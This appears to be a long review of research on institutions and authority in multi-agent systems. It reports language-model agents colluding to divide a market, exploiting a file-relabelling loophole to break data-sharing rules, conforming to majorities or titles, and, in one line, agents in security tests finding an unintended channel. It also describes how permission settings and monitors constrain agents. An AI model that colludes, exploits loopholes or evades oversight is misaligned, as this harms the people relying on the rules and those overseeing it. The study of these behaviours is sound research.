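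Suppose a village chieftain declares that everyone should pick apples, and a newcomer criticises a neighbor for picking them. If four villagers each rebuke the newcomer, and each rebuke lowers its payoff by 1, the newcomer loses 4 by using its own standard and would lose nothing by using the chieftain's. This meets the condition, which requires the newcomer to do strictly better with the chieftain's standard. If the villagers ignore mistaken criticism, the newcomer loses nothing under either standard and the condition fails. Aumann's more lenient definition allows ties. An institution therefore meets the stricter condition only in a group whose members lose something by punishing the wrong people.

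### Finding the chieftain that others obey

The formal condition describes a group that already has an authoritative institution, which a newcomer must identify. Sarkar and colleagues built the normative module, a component that language-model agents use to do this. Before acting, the agent asks its language model to predict whether the community would criticise the action and whether each institution would. It then gives more weight to institutions whose predicted judgements match the community's.

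The weights come from the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Every candidate starts with the same weight and loses part of it after each wrong prediction. The trace below is an invented example in which each error halves a candidate's weight. Chieftains A, B and C each declare a fruit, which counts as a prediction that the community will criticise anyone who picks a different one. The community follows B.

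| Day | Fruit declared by A, B and C | Weights before | Newcomer picks | Criticism? | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apples, bananas, apples | 1, 1, 1 | Apples (2 against 1) | Yes | ½, 1, ½ |
| 2 | Peaches, peaches, plums | ½, 1, ½ | Peaches (1½ against ½) | No | ½, 1, ¼ |
| 3 | Apples, plums, apples | ½, 1, ¼ | Plums (1 against ¾) | No | ¼, 1, ⅛ |

On the first day, the newcomer follows the majority of chieftains and gets into trouble. On the second day, it learns nothing about A, because A and B declared the same fruit and a newcomer can tell two institutions apart only when they disagree. By the third day, it follows B against the other two.

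The newcomer makes few mistakes even with many candidates, provided one candidate is never wrong. Whenever the newcomer predicts wrongly, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the update removes at least a quarter of the total. The candidate that is never wrong keeps its weight of 1, so the total can't fall below 1. The newcomer can therefore make at most three mistakes with three candidates, and at most 24 with 1,000. This guarantee assumes that the newcomer reads each institution's judgement and each response from the community correctly.

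Sarkar and colleagues tested the module with GPT-4 in a simulated village called Skymeadow. The villagers follow fixed programs, and the newcomer's only instruction on arrival is to "be a good citizen". Every half hour, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The agents then talk, pick fruit and may criticize one another. The researchers ran each version three times and measured what the newcomer picked once its behavior had settled, after four to eight rounds.

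In the first experiment, a single chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed the chieftain. With only one villager, the newcomer with the module often picked apples, especially when there were many fruits. With five villagers, it almost never did. A newcomer without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples, even though nobody else did and the villagers repeatedly criticised it.

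The second experiment had several chieftains, and all the villagers followed the same one, who recommended apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every version. The newcomer without it often failed to settle on apples, particularly when there were few villagers to criticise it.

The module clearly helped, but the experiments don't show that the newcomer had identified an authority. In the second experiment, all its neighbors were picking apples, so an agent that copied them would have scored just as well. As with the registry agent, a better test would be one where the chieftain switches to a new fruit and the newcomer picks before anyone else.

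In a sample dialogue from the experiments, the agents' talk doesn't match their actions. Four agents ignore Chieftain Ophilia's call for apples and remind one another that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, but then all four pick bananas.

### Punishment that nobody paid for

The largest gap in both the altar and the village experiments is that the designers supplied the motive for enforcing the rule. In the berry game, they rewarded agents for punishing the right targets. In the village, they programmed the neighbors to follow one chieftain and criticise those who didn't. The results show that agents can learn to take part in an enforcement system, but not how an institution comes to have authority among agents that are free to ignore it. Sarkar and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying they did not examine in depth what makes agents enforce or comply with a rule.

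Learning agents do sometimes punish without a specific reward for punishing. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices. But each program was retaliating against a rival that had taken its own customers, whereas a buyer that boycotts a supplier over someone else's late coffee has not been directly harmed.

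Experiments with language models give mixed results. In a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2025), which Anagnou and Salge summarise, 12 copies of one model decide how much to give one another over 12 rounds. Each copy writes its strategy in one sentence. The better-scoring half survive, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed.

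When agents could also spend resources to punish one another, copies of Claude did so sparingly and ended up with somewhat higher scores. Copies of Gemini punished so much that they lost resources. The models in this study are now old, and results varied between runs of the same model, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Still, the results show that giving agents a way to punish can make a group either richer or poorer.

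Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would also punish those who fail to punish, a practice that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. Metanorms did evolve, but when the prompts described the agents as very bold and very vengeful, the agents in two of ten runs cheated almost universally and punished those who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw punishing cheats as disruptive. An agent that learned what to avoid from the sanctions in these groups would have learned not to punish cheats.

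The agents received no direct reward for punishing, but as in the letter experiments, the experimenters decided what counted as success. Agents in the donor game were prompted to maximise their final holdings, and in both studies successful strategies spread to the next generation.

### Following the majority

A newcomer could also copy the majority without learning the group's institutions. Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a conformity experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. They picked questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then had the model answer last in a written conversation, after every other participant had given the same wrong answer. According to Anagnou and Salge, the models often abandoned their correct answers, and did so more when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

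Such a model may have treated the majority as evidence, which can be sensible. Bito and colleagues (2026) therefore used questions with no correct answer. Models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing their peers argue for the other option. They yielded more often when the peers supposedly had extra information. They also did so when the ballot was named instead of secret, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would have to keep working with the same peers. Five of the six models responded to at least some of these social pressures. Putting names on the ballots adds no evidence about the question, so these models behaved as though their reputation mattered.

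If agents adjust what they say to fit in, a newcomer can't easily tell from their statements what they would support. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts told 16 agents that they privately opposed the policy and four that they supported it. The study covered eight models and 100 scenarios.

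Between 64% and 94% of the opponents' public statements went along with the policy, depending on the model. This overstates the agents' enthusiasm, since the measure counts neutral statements as conformity. The agents also misjudged one another. After the discussion, copies of GPT-4o-mini estimated on average that 66% of the group privately opposed the policy, and copies of GPT-4o put the figure at 49%. The true share was 80%. (The figures for a third model, Kimi-K2.7, contradict each other. Its average estimate was 42%, yet almost none of its agents supposedly gave an estimate below 50%.)

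A public dissenter seldom increased open opposition by much. YS had one agent voice serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them, then measured whether open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. Opposition rose that much in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, 26% with Qwen3 and no more than 15% with each of the other six models. YS also tried two stronger messages on four of the models.

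| The dissenter's message | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether anyone else has concerns | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Mentions several people who privately agree | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| Reports an anonymous poll with 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

Here, publicly announcing a poll in which most members opposed the convention worked less well than a vague remark about private conversations. Lewis's theory implies the opposite, that a public announcement is the right way to end an unwanted convention. The announcement may have done worse partly because the agents had only one speaker's word for the poll. Still, correcting agents' beliefs about one another may not be enough to change how they act.

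YS argues that the conformity emerges from interaction, not instructions. The original prompts told opponents of the policy that others seemed supportive, and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Without these two lines, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%. But the prompts still described who had endorsed the policy, and the instructions for generating the scenarios required this description to attach negative social consequences to dissent. The two lines were therefore not the only cause of the conformity, but the prompt as a whole could still explain it.

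### Deference to a title

The same detail complicates the study's finding about authority. YS graded the endorsements in five steps, from a few peers mentioning the policy casually to an order from the top. Conformity hardly varied, ranging from 80% to 88%, and was highest for the casual remarks. Perhaps the models ignore how much authority stands behind a rule. But if even the casual remarks came with a warning that dissent would have bad consequences, the weakest grade still put pressure on the models to conform.

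In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) changed only an agent's title. Two agents compared two pieces of writing and discussed over 12 turns which was better. One agent was always called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or expert. The researchers measured how often the General Public agent agreed with the titled agent's first-turn verdict, and compared agreement before the titled agent had spoken with agreement at later turns.

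Agreement rose in nearly every case, and the increase came early. Choi and colleagues conclude that titles based on expertise or personal respect have more influence than titles based on formal position. Averages calculated from their results support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1. The table gives the rise in agreement, in percentage points, between the first and fourth turns for two collections of texts.

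| Titles | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, foreman, management | 2 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Supervisor, leader, mentor | 8 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Specialist, expert, attorney | 8 | 14 | 10 | 8 |

In a second experiment, which gives a better idea of how the titles work, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two agents both called General Public, kept the words and changed only the second agent's title. Without a special title, the second GPT-4o agent's verdict on the FairEval texts matched the first agent's opening verdict 91% of the time. This fell to 65% when the second agent was called an expert and 54% when it was called a judge. DeepSeek R1 showed a smaller drop on these texts and none on the others.

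Choi and colleagues infer that much of the influence comes from the titled agent's refusal to change its position, while the agent called General Public adapts to whoever it is talking to. Ruth's stubbornness about restaurants gave her the same kind of influence over her friends. If Choi and colleagues are right, a title can give an agent influence by changing how that agent behaves, even if it doesn't impress the others. The experiment used no low-status titles, such as student, so it can't show whether agents hold their positions because of high rank or whether any distinctive role would have the same effect.

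Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a more direct form of deference in groups that plan a task together. When the prompt identified one agent as an authority, agents later in the process consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favor of that agent's position. Majorities also won out over better-informed minorities over repeated rounds of discussion, even when the moderator initially disagreed with the majority.

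These findings are compatible with YS's if the presence of an authority signal matters more than its strength. Huang and colleagues introduced a cue that some agent was in charge, while YS compared stronger and weaker endorsements and had no condition without an endorsement.

Deferring to whoever has an impressive title is different from learning which institution a group follows, because the agent will obey the right chieftain only when the group happens to obey the same one. In Skymeadow, for example, GPT-4 without the normative module kept picking apples for a chieftain whom every villager ignored.

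## How do computer scientists specify an institution for software agents?

The newcomers in Skymeadow had to work out from their neighbors' behavior which chieftain had authority. Computer scientists more often specify the institution before any agent arrives, writing down what agents may do, who holds which powers and what happens when someone uses them.

### Laws chosen in advance

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed social laws, which are restrictions on agents' actions that designers choose in advance. They had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of a department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and if the robots had to negotiate or call a central controller whenever two of them met, the number of messages could become overwhelming. A law that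 every robot keep to the right would prevent head-on collisions and still let programmers choose their robots' routes.

A social law must also leave agents enough freedom to reach their goals. The formal definition has these parts:

- A constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), which forbids action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* is true. A social law *L* is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.
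- *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*) is the set of states an agent might end up in if it takes action *a* in state *s* under law *L*. There may be several, because the result also depends on the other agents.
- A plan gives an action for every state. It is legal if it never picks a forbidden action.
- The designer lists the states that agents may need to reach, called focal states (they have nothing to do with focal points). A law is useful if, for any two focal states, some legal plan is sure to take an agent from one to the other, whatever the other agents do.

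Suppose a one-lane ramp joins a port's gate to its loading bay, and crossing it takes a minute. Without a law, a lorry that enters the ramp may reach the other end or meet another lorry halfway. Suppose a law forbids entering from the gate in odd minutes and from the bay in even ones. A lorry at the gate can then wait for an even minute and be certain of reaching the bay. A total ban on entry would also prevent collisions, but it wouldn't be useful, since no lorry could load.

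Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof uses an agent that must pass through a row of states, choosing from a few actions in each. An action works only if the law forbids its opposite everywhere, so the same set of bans has to give the agent a working action in every state.

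Designers need to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, which makes the result less discouraging. The problem also becomes tractable if an agent consists of a small number of separate parts and only a few laws affect each part. For example, several traffic laws may affect a robot's position, but a rule about shutting windows would not.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares to show what a good law can achieve. Under the simplest law, every robot follows one fixed loop through all the squares. The robots never collide, even if they can't sense one another, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot needs 9,999 steps to return to the square it has just left. The second law requires robots that can sense others one square away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and sets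 rules for moving within each block. Under this law, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long. This holds for large grids with few robots, because the number of robots can grow only with the square root of *n*.

All these results assume that every agent obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage rogue agents could do. Their definition also leaves out incentives. Lorry drivers have good reason to follow the ramp rule if the others do. A law telling agents to wait their turn at the booking service could count as equally useful, even though each agent would gain by breaking it.

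### Powers and permissions

A social law restricts actions that agents could take without it, such as turning left. Other actions, such as selling something at auction, are impossible without rules. Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", covers these actions, and computer scientists call rules of this form constitutive rules. In an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid.

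Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of this relation in 1996. They write *A* ⇒ₛ *B* when *A* counts as *B* in institution *s*. Ordinary logical implication doesn't capture this relation, because if *A* implies *B*, then *A* also implies "*B* or *C*" for any *C*. If a chair's words count as closing a meeting, it would be odd to say they also count as closing the meeting or approving a budget. Counting as also differs from causing. Clicking a button causes a message to reach the auction's server, and the message counts as a bid. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* offers a logic that distinguishes the two relations.

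An agent has an institutionalised power if an institution's rules allow it to create or change institutional facts, usually by performing a particular act. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of a chair who closes a meeting by banging a mallet. The meeting stays open if anyone else bangs it.

Artikis and colleagues distinguish such a power from physical ability and from permission. An auction shows how the three come apart.

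| Case | Can it send a bid? | Does it have the power to bid? | May it bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member bids within its credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A member with an overdue invoice bids. The rules forbid this, but the auction honors the bid and fines the member | Yes | Yes | No |
| An outsider bids. No rule forbids this, but the auction ignores it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A member in good standing has lost its connection | No | Yes | Yes |

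If a designer recorded only permissions, the second case would be unclear. The seller needs to know whether a forbidden bid is void or can still win, because a winning bid creates a contract. Artikis and colleagues call a bid valid if the bidder had the power to make it at the time. Some institutions permit agents to do whatever they have the power to do, but a designer can't assume that all do.

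Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, likewise argue that any reasonably complete model needs rules about powers as well as permissions and obligations. Some powers concern other powers, as when an official can appoint someone to a post that carries powers of its own. They criticise role-based access control, in which an organisation attaches permissions to roles and assigns users to them. An influential description of this method introduces a role as a set of permissions but soon adds tasks, responsibilities and qualifications, without explaining how these fit together.

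Artikis and colleagues write specifications in languages that a program can run. Given the starting state and a record of events, the program works out each agent's current powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions. In one of their examples, a map-making agent invites bids to explore a region and awards the job to one bidder. A valid award obliges the winner to report its findings, and the map-maker must pay once the winner has reported. An agent that crashes partway through can use the same program to reconstruct what it missed.

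### An auction in an electronic institution

An electronic institution is a software environment that admits agents from different owners and controls how they deal with one another. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives a full formal model of such institutions, illustrated with a Spanish fish market.

Agents take part through roles, such as buyer, auctioneer and accountant. Rules can make two roles incompatible, so the auctioneer can't also be a buyer. The agents meet in scenes, such as registration, the auction and the settling of accounts. Each scene has a protocol that fixes who can say what at each stage, and when an agent can join or leave. Transitions connect the scenes and control which agents can move from one to the next.

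Each agent must send its messages through its own governor, a program that works with the program managing the scene to check each message against the protocol. A valid message can change the institution's records, for example by reducing a buyer's credit.

The following run uses invented numbers for a coffee lot in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone bids. The price starts at 60 and falls in steps of 10, and the seller's reserve price is 30. Buyer A has 100 in credit and buyer B has 40. The auction house takes 4% of the sale price.

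| Event | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The auctioneer offers the lot at 60 | None | Buyers can bid |
| Nobody bids for 200 milliseconds | None | The price falls to 50 |
| The auctioneer calls 50 | 50 is above the reserve price | Buyers can bid |
| B bids 50 | B's credit is only 40 | The software discards the bid |
| A bids 50 | A's credit covers the price | The auctioneer can declare a winner |
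| The auctioneer declares A the winner | None | A's credit falls to 50 and the house earns 2 |

In the terms used earlier, B was able to send the message but didn't have the power to buy at that price. A now leaves the auction through a transition with two ways out. A buyer with no purchases can go straight to the exit, but A has bought something and has to go to the accounts scene.

A designer can check some properties of such a specification before any agent uses it. For instance, every role that can enter a scene must have a way to leave it. If the designer forgot to list an exit for the auctioneer, a check would reveal that the auctioneer would be stuck in the scene. Recent experiments give language-model agents a similar map of permitted states and moves, called a governance graph.

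The institution controls only what passes through it. Two buyers who agreed by telephone not to bid against each other would bypass their governors, and agents in OpenAI's security tests did find a channel they weren't supposed to have. The software also can't check whether the bags contain the coffee the seller described. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, describes one system for electronic contracts that gets such information from reports by agents with the power to make them. If a delivery agent with that power falsely reported that the coffee had arrived, the institution would record a delivery that never happened.

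### Preventing a breach or punishing it

The auction software made it impossible for B to buy on credit it didn't have. Making a rule impossible to break is called regimentation, a term that Jones and Sergot introduced in 1993. Artikis and colleagues describe two ways to do it. An auction can block a forbidden bid from arriving, or it can change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect.

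A sanction penalizes a breach but doesn't prevent it. The fish market's full rules combine prevention and sanctions. A bid beyond the buyer's credit is void, and the buyer can't return to the auction until the accounts office has restored that credit. The scene that d'Inverno and colleagues specify in detail leaves out this penalty.

In the booking game, a limit on requests is a form of regimentation because it makes flooding impossible. It works even if agents don't know the rule, care about it or expect others to follow it. With a penalty, agents can still flood, and they are deterred only if they expect someone to detect the breach and impose the penalty.

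Software can enforce a limit on requests, but it can't prevent a supplier from sending stale coffee. Artikis and colleagues think that opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited, so institutions also need sanctions. Regimentation may be unwise even where it is possible, because a fixed limit would also stop an agent that urgently needed extra requests to reroute a lorry carrying medicine. d'Inverno and colleagues report a similar argument from researchers who want agents to be able to break rules, because a breach sometimes serves the group's goals better than compliance. Those researchers also point out that human legal systems work by allowing breaches and responding to them.

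Fornara and colleagues suggest that electronic markets may need full regimentation, while conflict resolution may not. They also distinguish material sanctions, such as fines, from damage to an agent's reputation. A fine is probably better when other agents can't use information about reputation, for example because a cheat can return under a new name. But higher fines also make contracts riskier, so raising them too far may deter honest agents from trading.

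### Measuring authority by joint approval

Many current language-model agents work under permission settings, which restrict their actions or require someone to approve them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these settings actually limit an agent. For each outcome, such as the deletion of a file outside the agent's workspace, it identifies who must take part for that outcome to occur.

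Computer scientists call each participant a principal, whether it is the user, the main AI assistant or an AI reviewer. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals who can bring about an outcome together, but not if any one of them is missing. If a bank's case handler can pay a client directly, the handler forms such a coalition alone. If a payment reviewer must also approve, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, every group of three members is a minimal sufficient coalition.

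Chen and colleagues then compute two main figures for a system. System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that some coalition can bring about:

*v* = (number of possible outcomes) / (number of listed outcomes).

Authority separation is the average number of principals needed. If *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, the measure is

*m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over all possible outcomes) / (number of possible outcomes).

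They applied these measures to three coding assistants (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI) in 13 configurations, using a list of 599 outcomes. The table shows some of the results.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Average number of principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan | 537 | 1.000 |
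| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, plan | 76 | – |

Full access hardly changes which outcomes Codex can produce, but it removes the need for the user's agreement. When Codex asks for approval, the assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only if the user agrees. With full access, it can produce all 599 alone.

OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent without changing the outcomes it can bring about. The agent can't edit files with the usual tool, but it can still edit them with shell commands or delegate the work to another agent. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes shell access, which makes most of the outcomes impossible.

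The number of agents is also a poor guide to how well a system divides authority. Chen and colleagues score each principal by giving it 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and so on, then averaging over all 599 outcomes. When Codex asks for approval, its assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with one partner, which gives it a score of 0.764. Any further assistants it starts also score 0.764, and the first assistant's score doesn't fall. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because the new agents can do the same things independently. Under authority separation, a new participant has to agree before the others can act. For example, if any one of three administrators can remove a supplier from the coffee registry, adding a fourth makes wrongful removal easier, while requiring two signatures makes it harder.

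These figures describe what is possible and don't measure how often it happens. A user who approves every request without reading it still counts as a second principal. So does an AI reviewer, even if it runs on the same model as the assistant and tends to make the same mistakes. The average also weights all outcomes equally, so a small change in it could hide a large change in risk.

### Authorised or obeyed

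Mailath and colleagues also define authority by what a person or group can bring about, but their definition depends on how others respond to messages. Chen and colleagues start from a system's permissions and approval rules. The same agent can have authority under one approach and not the other, because a specification sets out who is authorised to do something, while an equilibrium model predicts whom others will obey.

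| | Agents in the trade follow it | Agents in the trade ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | A registry that the members appointed, whose choice of protocol they all adopt | An arbitrator named in the contract, whose rulings nobody acts on |
| **Not authorised** | A hobbyist's bot whose list of unreliable suppliers every buyer uses | A stranger's list that nobody reads |

The arbitrator in the top right cell may have all the powers that Jones and Sergot describe, so that its message counts as a ruling and the institution's records correctly show that the supplier is in breach. But the supplier loses nothing if its customers keep buying. An audit of the bot's permissions would show only that it can publish a web page, even though its list could ruin a supplier. A firm that wants to know who has influence over its agents therefore has to study both their permissions and their behavior.

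Software can make an institution's declarations take effect automatically. When the auctioneer declares a winner, a program reduces the buyer's credit at once, whatever the buyer thinks of the auctioneer. This is a problem for the view that laws are cheap talk, which depends on the claim that a law leaves everyone's options unchanged. That claim holds for a written rule against sending too many requests, but a program that rejects the excess requests takes away the option of breaking the rule.

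The argument still applies to the people who run the program, who could remove the limit while the rule remains in force. Similarly, the auction's record of a buyer's credit has value only if a bank honors it.

Access controls differ from talk because they keep working until someone changes them, so nobody has to decide to enforce the rule each time an agent sends a request. An agent that must book a slot within a second also can't wait for an administrator to relent. Compliance then depends more on the few people who can change the settings than on the thousands of agents that use the service.

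## Do institutions change how language-model agents behave?

Researchers have begun to place language-model agents under institutions like these and measure the effects. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) finds that changing only the rules of exchange can shift outcomes about as much as switching between very different model families. The reason agents comply is less clear. They may comply because they expect other agents to, as the theory of authority supposes, or because a program penalises them if they don't.

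### A market that two firms can divide

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an institution could stop language models from colluding in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms can each make products A and B, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity of that product. Firm 1 can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make B for 40 and A for 50. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 722 per round.

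The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If firm 1 makes 30 units of A and firm 2 makes 30 units of B, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 900. Either firm could then earn 1,000 in a single round by also making 10 units of the other's product, so the division lasts only if both firms pass up that gain. In a 2024 experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms run by language models divided markets this way without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

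The new experiment graded collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe). The grade depends on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium. One measure is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In the example, it rises from about 0.54 when the firms compete to 1 when they divide the market completely. This 86% increase is above the 80% threshold for severe collusion.

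### Warnings, fines and suspensions

The institution is a governance graph with four main states.

| State | Consequence for the firm | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and at least $200 | Stops showing signs of collusion, or spends a credit earned by doing so |
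| Suspended | Can't produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A program called the Oracle looks for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output in step or one firm dominating a product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits a penalty, then applies and records it. Before each round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

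A penalty deters collusion if *pS* ≥ *Δπ*, where *p* is the chance of triggering it, *S* is the expected loss from it and *Δπ* is the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm about 178 per round, and a 35% fine on a profit of 900 costs 315. The fine therefore deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with two other conditions. In one, the firms had no institution. In the other, their prompts contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion and market division but set no penalties. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs in each condition.

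| | No institution | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six configurations, but the written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean collusion tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

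Penalties probably explain much of the difference. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. A firm did not need to expect its competitor to comply or punish anyone, because the software deducted fines from its profits.

But the experiment can't show how much the penalties contributed, because the governed firms also received more information. Their notices changed each round and included instructions to diversify, while the written prohibition stayed the same. The Oracle also penalised the signs of collusion that determined the final grade. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid those signs without becoming equally competitive in other ways.

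### When a written rule is enough

Written rules sometimes work. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results from POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. The paper covers 5,280 episodes in five studies, the largest with 2,304 episodes.

In the main study, an agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. Sending the file to a specialist at another organisation, Beta, is worth 10 but breaks a rule unless the agent first gets approval. Getting approval reduces the value to 9. Keeping the work inside Alpha is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the episode. As that value fell, the violation rate among agents that had not been told of the rule rose from 0% to 20.8%.

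Abdullah X compared six arrangements using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each arrangement had 384 episodes.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
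| Software that checks the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Software that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The weaker software had a deliberate loophole. In some episodes, relabelling or otherwise transforming the file loosened its current permission, although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations under this software occurred in those episodes, and DeepSeek committed 18 of them.

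The detailed written rule and the stronger software both prevented every violation. The agents never tried to send the file improperly under the written rule, but with the software they tried in 51 episodes, and the software blocked them each time. They then found an acceptable way to finish the task in 44 of those episodes.

The short rule reduced violations by about 5 percentage points overall, but it did not reliably weaken the effect of making the internal route less attractive (*p* = 0.12). Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a smaller study with three other models and stronger temptations, the violation rate was 40.3% without a rule, 13.9% with the weaker software, and again zero with the detailed rule or the stronger software.

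Only one language model made decisions in each of these episodes, since the specialists were part of the simulation. The agent therefore had no reason to consider whether other agents would comply, and under the detailed written rule it faced no penalty either. It complied because its model tends to follow clear instructions, which is a third possible explanation for compliance under any institution.

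This may also explain why the written prohibition was so much less effective in the Cournot market. Firms there were prompted to maximise their long-run profit and had to judge for themselves how much specialisation counted as collusion. The POLIS rule identified the forbidden action and offered legitimate alternatives with little downside.

POLIS also included one test that changed only what agents knew. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the software capped every request at 30. When the agents could see the cap, some that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to maximise their own side's payoff, and from 2 to 16 among those told to maximise the group's welfare. The cap had become a weak and unhelpful focal point. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both figures to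 zero.

### Punishing crimes or blocking them

Emergence World, a simulated town from the company Emergence AI, had a constitution and a police station, but nothing happened when an agent reported a crime. Across five runs with different models, outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the death of every agent. For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built their own version of the town to test the effect of enforcement. They used ten copies of a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in the original.

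In one condition of a study, victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the software punished the offender if it could prove the report. Another condition recorded every action with a digital signature, so the software could prove any accurate report. In the strictest condition, the software blocked crimes before they took effect. The table gives totals for five runs of each condition. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes.

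| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

Punishment did not deter Anchor, an agent whose profile told it to create conflict through physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. The other agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, but the results varied widely between runs and victims seldom reported anything. Blocking, a form of regimentation, worked in every run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the blocking system, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their runs.

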